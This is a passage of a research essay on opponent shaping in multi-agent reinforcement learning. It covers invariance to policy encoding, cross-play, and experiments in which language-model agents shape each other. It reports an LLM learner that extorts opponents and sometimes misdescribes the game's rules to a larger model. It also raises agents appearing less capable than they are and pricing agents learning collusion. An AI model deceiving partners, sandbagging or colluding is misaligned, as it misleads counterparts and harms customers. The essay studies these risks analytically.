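Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without an explicit shaping term. They trained recurrent networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy with randomly drawn probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the moves so far and adjust their play within the game. This is in-context learning, in which the network's weights stay the same and only its memory of the game changes.

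Both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried led learning agents to cooperate across ten runs. When the researchers removed the fixed partners, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents defected. Further experiments support the extortion account given earlier. An agent trained only on fixed partners learned to adapt to them quickly. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting that adaptation. Two such extortioners then moved each other towards cooperation, although with one algorithm some pairs later went back to defecting.

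Here the partner's in-context adaptation replaces the imagined gradient step, and the mixture of training partners replaces assumptions about the partner's learning rule. The way policies are parameterized can still affect learning through that mixture. Weis and colleagues drew each of their fixed partners' cooperation probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so 10% of them were below 0.05 or above 0.95. If they had drawn log-odds uniformly between −5 and 5, about 41% would have been that extreme. An agent would then have met many more nearly deterministic partners, and different inferences would have been useful against them. Weis and colleagues tested what happens without the fixed partners, but that test does not show how much the distribution of those partners matters.

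### Shaping beliefs

In hidden-role games such as Avalon, players do not know who is on which team, and what they believe about each other strongly affects how they act. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* introduces D-BOS, which shapes these beliefs instead of the opponent's weights. Let *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*) be the probability that an observer assigns to the agent having role *z*. After seeing action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, the observer updates by Bayes' rule, which we can write as a softmax over roles:

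*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = softmax(log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, ·) + log *b*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *o*<sub>*t*</sub>, *z*) is the probability that the agent would take this action in role *z*, given what it observes. For example, if the observer considers two roles equally likely and the action has probability 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, the observer's belief in the first role rises to two thirds. D-BOS applies several such updates in sequence, estimates how valuable the resulting beliefs are to the agent, and differentiates that estimate with respect to the agent's parameters.

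The belief update in D-BOS uses only action probabilities, so it is the same however the agent's and observer's policies are parameterized. But the programmer has to choose the list of possible roles, the number of updates to look ahead and a model of what each observer can see, and these choices affected the results. In Avalon, D-BOS with three updates won 42% of games, compared with 34% for the same learner without shaping. When it modelled each observer's view separately, it won 56% with one update and 51% with three. In another hidden-role game, it won about 21% of games with three updates and 7% with five, though the uncertainty was large. These figures measure the shaping agent's success against opponents that trained alongside it, so they are not evidence that D-BOS leads to mutual cooperation.

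### The agent's own encoding

All of these methods change how the agent computes its incentives. The agent must then turn those incentives into new parameters, and most of the methods do this with ordinary gradients or with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. The updates therefore still depend on the matrix *G*₁ or something like it.

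To see the effect, take the two-round example of Advantage Alignment with β = 2 and encode agent 1's policy in Zhao and colleagues' plain and transformed tables. The table gives the first change in each log-odds per unit of learning rate:

| Optimizer | Agent 1's table | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | plain | −0.25 | +0.06 | −0.44 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| Gradient | transformed | +0.38 | +0.69 | −0.31 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
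| Adam | plain | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Adam | transformed | +1 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

With the plain table, agent 1 begins to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection. With the transformed table, it also cooperates more in the opening round and after mutual defection. Both agents start from the same policy and have the same incentives, and agent 2's encoding does not affect the result. The transformed table moved the agent towards defection in the earlier LOLA example but makes it too forgiving here, so the encoding does not consistently favour either outcome.

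Adam reduces the effect of a change of units but does not fix this. Under Adam, writing a parameter as twice a new one doubles its speed instead of quadrupling it. Like a diagonal Fisher matrix, Adam cannot correct for the transformed table. Several of these methods also use proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose objective gives no further gain once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value. This limits how far the policy moves, but each step towards the limit is still an ordinary or Adam step.

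One of Weis and colleagues' two algorithms largely avoids the problem. Predictive Policy Improvement first defines a new policy directly,

π(*a* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *x*) exp(β*Q̂*(*x*, *a*))

where *x* is the history of the game, *p* is the network's current prediction of its own action and *Q̂* is the estimated value of each action. The agent plays this policy, and a network with fresh random weights then learns to predict the recorded games. As in other function-space updates, the target depends on the old weights only through the network's predictions. The match is not exact, because the new network also trains on games from earlier rounds of learning, and its architecture affects how it generalizes from them.

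No one appears to have directly tested these methods under equivalent encodings. The closest test is the experiment in which Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents escaped mutual defection. The researchers calculated the slope at exact defection using probabilities, but trained the agents only using log-odds, starting from a cooperation probability of about 1%. Running Advantage Alignment with both of Zhao and colleagues' tables would be more informative and take little compute. Because the method never uses the opponent's policy parameters, re-encoding only one agent would show how much that agent's own encoding matters.

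## Whether real opponents learn as the update assumes

An invariant update predicts the same learning step for any two opponents with the same policy. Real opponents with the same policy can learn differently, because each has its own parameters and optimizer. To influence what a particular opponent learns, an agent therefore seems to need information about that opponent's parameters and optimizer, which an invariant update discards.

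### When the invariant prediction is wrong

Suppose agent 2 has a small network whose log-odds of cooperating are *b* + *wx*, where *x* is 1 if agent 1 just cooperated and 0 otherwise. Both *b* and *w* start at zero, so agent 2 initially cooperates with probability 0.5. If agent 1 cooperated in the last round, agent 1 copies agent 2's last move. If agent 1 defected, it cooperates with probability 0.2 whatever agent 2 did. We use the original payoffs and long-run averages.

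Agent 1 rewards cooperation only in rounds when it cooperates itself, and it is more likely to cooperate just after it has cooperated. Agent 2's return therefore rises with its probability of cooperating after agent 1 cooperates, with a slope of 6/49, and falls with its probability of cooperating after agent 1 defects, with a slope of −15/49. With respect to the log-odds of cooperating, these slopes are a quarter as large, about 0.031 and −0.077.

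A table would adjust the two responses separately. In the network, the bias *b* affects both responses, so its slope is the sum of their slopes, −0.046, while the slope for *w* is 0.031. A gradient step lowers the log-odds after defection by 0.046 per unit of learning rate. After cooperation, the changes in *b* and *w* partly cancel, and the log-odds fall by only 0.015.

| Prediction of agent 2's step | Log-odds after cooperation | Log-odds after defection |
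|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, equal weights | +0.24 | −0.61 |
| Natural gradient, visit weights | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Ordinary gradient in *b* and *w* | −0.015 | −0.046 |
| Adam's first step in *b* and *w* | 0 | −1 |

The learning rate affects the size of these changes but not their signs. Both invariant rules predict that agent 2 will cooperate more after cooperation, as would a proximal update with a KL penalty and a small step. If agent 2 uses ordinary gradients, it will instead cooperate less after cooperation. If it uses Adam, its first step will not change how often it cooperates after cooperation.

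Because of the shared bias, when agent 1 gives agent 2 an extra incentive to cooperate after cooperation, agent 2's log-odds of cooperating after defection also rise, by half as much. Agent 1 could use this spillover if it knew the network, but an invariant prediction omits it. So an agent that can read its opponent's weights and knows its optimizer should predict the opponent's step from both. In that case, LOLA's sensitivity to the opponent's weights reflects a real difference between opponents.

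### What an agent can know about its opponent

Agents made by different developers usually see only each other's moves, and many combinations of network, weights and optimizer would produce the same moves. An agent that fits a network to those moves and differentiates through it is still guessing how the opponent learns. In Zhao and colleagues' opponent-model experiment, a bad guess almost eliminated cooperation.

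An invariant prediction can also be wrong, as the example shows. Its advantage is that the programmer has to state its assumptions as a step size, a divergence and a weighting of situations, instead of leaving them implicit in the choice of network.

The objection also doesn't apply to making the agent's *own* step invariant. An agent's own encoding contains no information about its opponent, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring that encoding. It would therefore be sensible to combine an invariant step for the agent with the most realistic available prediction of the opponent's learning. Outer POLA already does this when it has access to the weights of an opponent that learns by ordinary gradients.

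But better prediction does not necessarily bring more cooperation. Two LOLA agents model each other incorrectly, and that mistake seems to help them escape mutual defection. POLA agents make a similar mistake by treating each other as naive proximal learners. Accurate prediction helps an agent that wants a high return from a particular opponent, which it may get by extorting that opponent.

An agent could also learn from experience how opponents respond, as M-FOS does in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022). The essay *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* describes an experiment in which Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a recurrent network to how people learned in simple choice tasks, then trained an agent to steer the network. The agent's strategies also worked on real people. This approach avoids guessing anyone's parameters, but an agent can be badly wrong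 about learners unlike those it trained on.

### When independently trained agents meet

Most opponent-shaping experiments measure self-play, in which agents that trained together are also tested together. In cross-play, agents from separate training runs meet for the first time. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compared the two. LOLA agents cooperated in both settings in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. They had more trouble in an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky:

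| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to match, but the row player prefers B and the column player prefers S. Either outcome is defensible, since B gives the higher total payoff and S gives more equal payoffs. A third option, tossing a shared coin, maximizes the product of the two players' expected payoffs.

LOLA does not explicitly specify which outcome is fair. In self-play, its agents settled on different efficient outcomes in different runs, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when paired. Each had learned to cooperate with a partner that shared its convention. A policy's encoding can change basins of attraction, so it might also affect which convention a pair learns, though Stastny and colleagues did not test this. A learning rule that is invariant to the encoding would remove that source of disagreement, but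 not the effect of different starting policies or random seeds.

Stastny and colleagues also tested a method with an explicit standard of fairness, in which agents follow a policy that maximizes a chosen measure of joint welfare and punish departures from it. They used a version of the Coin Game in which the most valuable coins require both players but benefit one of them more. On a scale where 0 means cooperation broke down and 1 is the best outcome under one of the welfare measures, two agents that maximized total reward scored 0.82. When one of them met an agent that also cared about inequality, the score fell to 0.12, though it was 0.92 with the roles reversed. Replacing the inequality-averse agent with one that could switch between the two standards raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

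A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's standard. But if neither gives way, both do badly. Suppose each player in the asymmetric game insists on its preferred equilibrium. The row player then cannot average more than 2, because if it did, it would have had a reason to abandon the S equilibrium. By the same argument, the column player cannot average more than 1. These are upper limits, and two players who never match get nothing.

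Later cross-play results mostly concern games that do not raise this problem. The essay on manipulation and cooperation describes a Coin Game league in which ten runs of each method played ten runs of every other. The entrants included Advantage Alignment, LOQA, POLA, M-FOS and several fixed strategies. On the essay's reading, every kind of opponent except unconditional cooperators benefited from meeting an Advantage Alignment agent. But the ordinary Coin Game has one natural form of cooperation, in which each agent takes coins of its own colour. The tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* also matched different learning rules, but all of its cooperation games were symmetric.

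The essay adds a speculative but plausible worry about agents that misjudge each other's abilities. An agent that mistakes a near-equal for a weak learner may try to exploit it and start a damaging conflict. Agents would then sometimes have a reason to appear less capable than they are.

### Experiments with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another through play alone. Both agents were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and learned with PPO. In each trial they played five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The naive learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial and had a running count of the outcomes in its prompt.

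In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners ended at 1.00 each. A shaper averaged 3.96 over five seeds while its opponent scored 0.10, so the opponent kept cooperating with an agent that almost always defected. The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where the shaper's own payoffs favoured cooperation. There, a shaper and a naive learner each scored 3.96, compared with 1.30 for two naive learners.

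The result held when the opponents' initial cooperation rates were about 25%, 50% or 75%. The extra information in the shaper's prompt did not cause the result, since an ordinary learner that received counts from the current episode still ended in mutual defection.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed for mutual cooperation instead. They used Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger open model from Alibaba. On average, the agent played half of its games against its current version and half against saved earlier versions. The agents played a disguised prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In one, Trust-and-Split, they exchanged messages about how much they valued some coins before each proposed a division.

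| Average payoff per round in self-play | Ordinary training | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 |

Full cooperation would yield 3 in the first game and about 50 in the second. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from a comparison with three seeds, in which the ordinary learners also trained against saved versions. The other figures come from eight seeds.

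Piche and colleagues then froze the Trust-and-Split agents and trained new selfish learners against them, and these learners ended up cooperating. When the fixed opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the same kind of learner exploited it, sometimes by misdescribing the game's rules.

Two of the eight seeds became greedy instead of cooperating, and with so few seeds the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Piche and colleagues also paired only agents from the same seed, so they did not test whether separate runs had learned compatible conventions. When they used the Qwen settings to train Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

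Neither study trained all of the model's weights. Both used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze a weight matrix *W*₀ and learn a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + *sBA*

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. The Gemma agents used rank 2, with adapters on only two kinds of attention weights, and also trained a small component that estimated returns. The Qwen agents used rank 32. If *G* is the slope of the return with respect to *W*, a small gradient step in the adapter changes *W* by approximately

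η*s*²(*GA*ᵀ*A* + *BB*ᵀ*G*)

whereas training *W* directly would change it by η*G*. Doubling *B* and halving *A* leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but it divides the first part of the step by four and multiplies the second by four. In the usual set-up *B* starts at zero and *A* is random, so two new adapters give identical behaviour but begin to learn in different directions. Adam, which Piche and colleagues used, changes the formula without removing this dependence.

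Neither study tested how much this matters. All the Gemma experiments used the same rank and type of adapter for both players, and Piche and colleagues did not compare their adapters with full training. So we don't know whether the Gemma shaper could exploit an opponent that trained all of its weights, or whether the Qwen agents would reach the same conventions with another adapter.

Many deployed language models do not update their weights between conversations, but they can still adapt to their context. Weis and colleagues showed, with much smaller networks, that other agents can learn to extort agents that adapt this way too. Against an opponent that adapts only through its context, predicting the next weight update would be irrelevant, however accurately the prediction represented the adapter.

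### What a developer should report

A claim that a learning rule "secures cooperation" is incomplete without the assumptions behind its predictions. A developer should fix these in advance and report them:

- **The opponent's assumed learner.** This includes its goal, trainable parameters and optimizer, how many steps the agent anticipates, and whether the agent knows these facts or guesses them.
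- **The lookahead rate.** Because its meaning depends on the encoding, the developer should also say how far the predicted policy typically moves. In Advantage Alignment, the weight β plays this role and depends on the payoff units. Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 after dividing rewards by 5 in one game, and β = 1 and 2 after dividing by 100 in the others, so the three values are not directly comparable.
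- **The divergence.** Even "KL" is ambiguous, because the divergence from the old policy to the new one differs from the reverse. In the earlier proximal example with a large step, switching the direction changes the new probability from 0.29 to 0.31.
- **The state weighting.** Equal weights and visit weights can lead the same naive learners to defection and cooperation respectively.

The developer should also describe the agent's own encoding unless its update is demonstrably invariant.

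A *reparameterization test* checks that invariance. The developer writes the same policy in two ways and confirms that the action probabilities agree in every situation, including rare ones, because those are where threats of punishment apply. For a table, the developer can use an invertible matrix to produce the second version. For an adapter, the developer can replace *B* and *A* with *BM* and *M*⁻¹*A*, where *M* is any invertible matrix.

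Both versions then take one update with the same settings and the same sampled games. A useful score is the divergence between the two updated policies, divided by their average divergence from the starting policy. An invariant update scores zero. In the example that opened this section, ordinary gradient steps in a log-odds table and in the network's two weights would score about two thirds if both used the same small learning rate. Full training runs should follow, because small differences can grow or lead into different basins. These runs should use the same settings for both versions, without retuning for each.

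The developer should run this test separately on the agent's own policy and on its model of the opponent. If the agent can read the opponent's real weights, a high score for the opponent model may be correct. In that case, it is better to compare the predicted step with the step the opponent actually takes.

A *cross-play test* checks whether agents still cooperate when they get new partners. The developer trains many agents with different seeds, encodings and learning rules, then pairs agents that didn't train together. Eight seeds would give 28 new pairs, or 56 if the players' roles differ. At least one game should have several outcomes that seem fair but that the players rank differently. Some partners should always defect, and others should keep learning with different networks and optimizers. Testing only frozen policies would miss agents like DUOS, which exploited a naive learner by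 continually changing its own play.

The report should give each player's return as well as the total. In the Gemma prisoner's dilemma, the shaper raised the total from 2.00 to 4.06 while reducing its opponent's return from 1.00 to 0.10. A developer who looked only at the total might mistake this exploitation for partial cooperation.

### When reciprocity is unwanted

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pricing algorithms, where learning to reciprocate would amount to collusion.

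Suppose two shops can charge 10 or 8 for a product that costs them 4. There are 100 customers, who all buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices are equal. The shops' profits are:

| | Charge 10 | Charge 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 10** | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| **Charge 8** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means charging the higher price. Two naive learners would tend to undercut each other, but if both agents learned tit-for-tat, they would keep the price at 10 because each would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Their joint profit would rise from 400 to 600, and the customers would pay the extra 200.

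Colluding agents could do very well on both tests, since they might learn to collude under every encoding and with every new partner. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that POLA could learn undesirable behaviour in a way that does not depend on the parameterization. The learning rule treats this case the same as a beneficial one because neither agent's return includes the customers' losses. A developer has to decide whether reciprocity is desirable before training for it, and should measure its effects on people who are not players. For pricing, the developer could use cross-play with a rival that cuts its price once. An algorithm that retaliates and then returns to the high price when its rival does has learned the behaviour that makes collusion stable.
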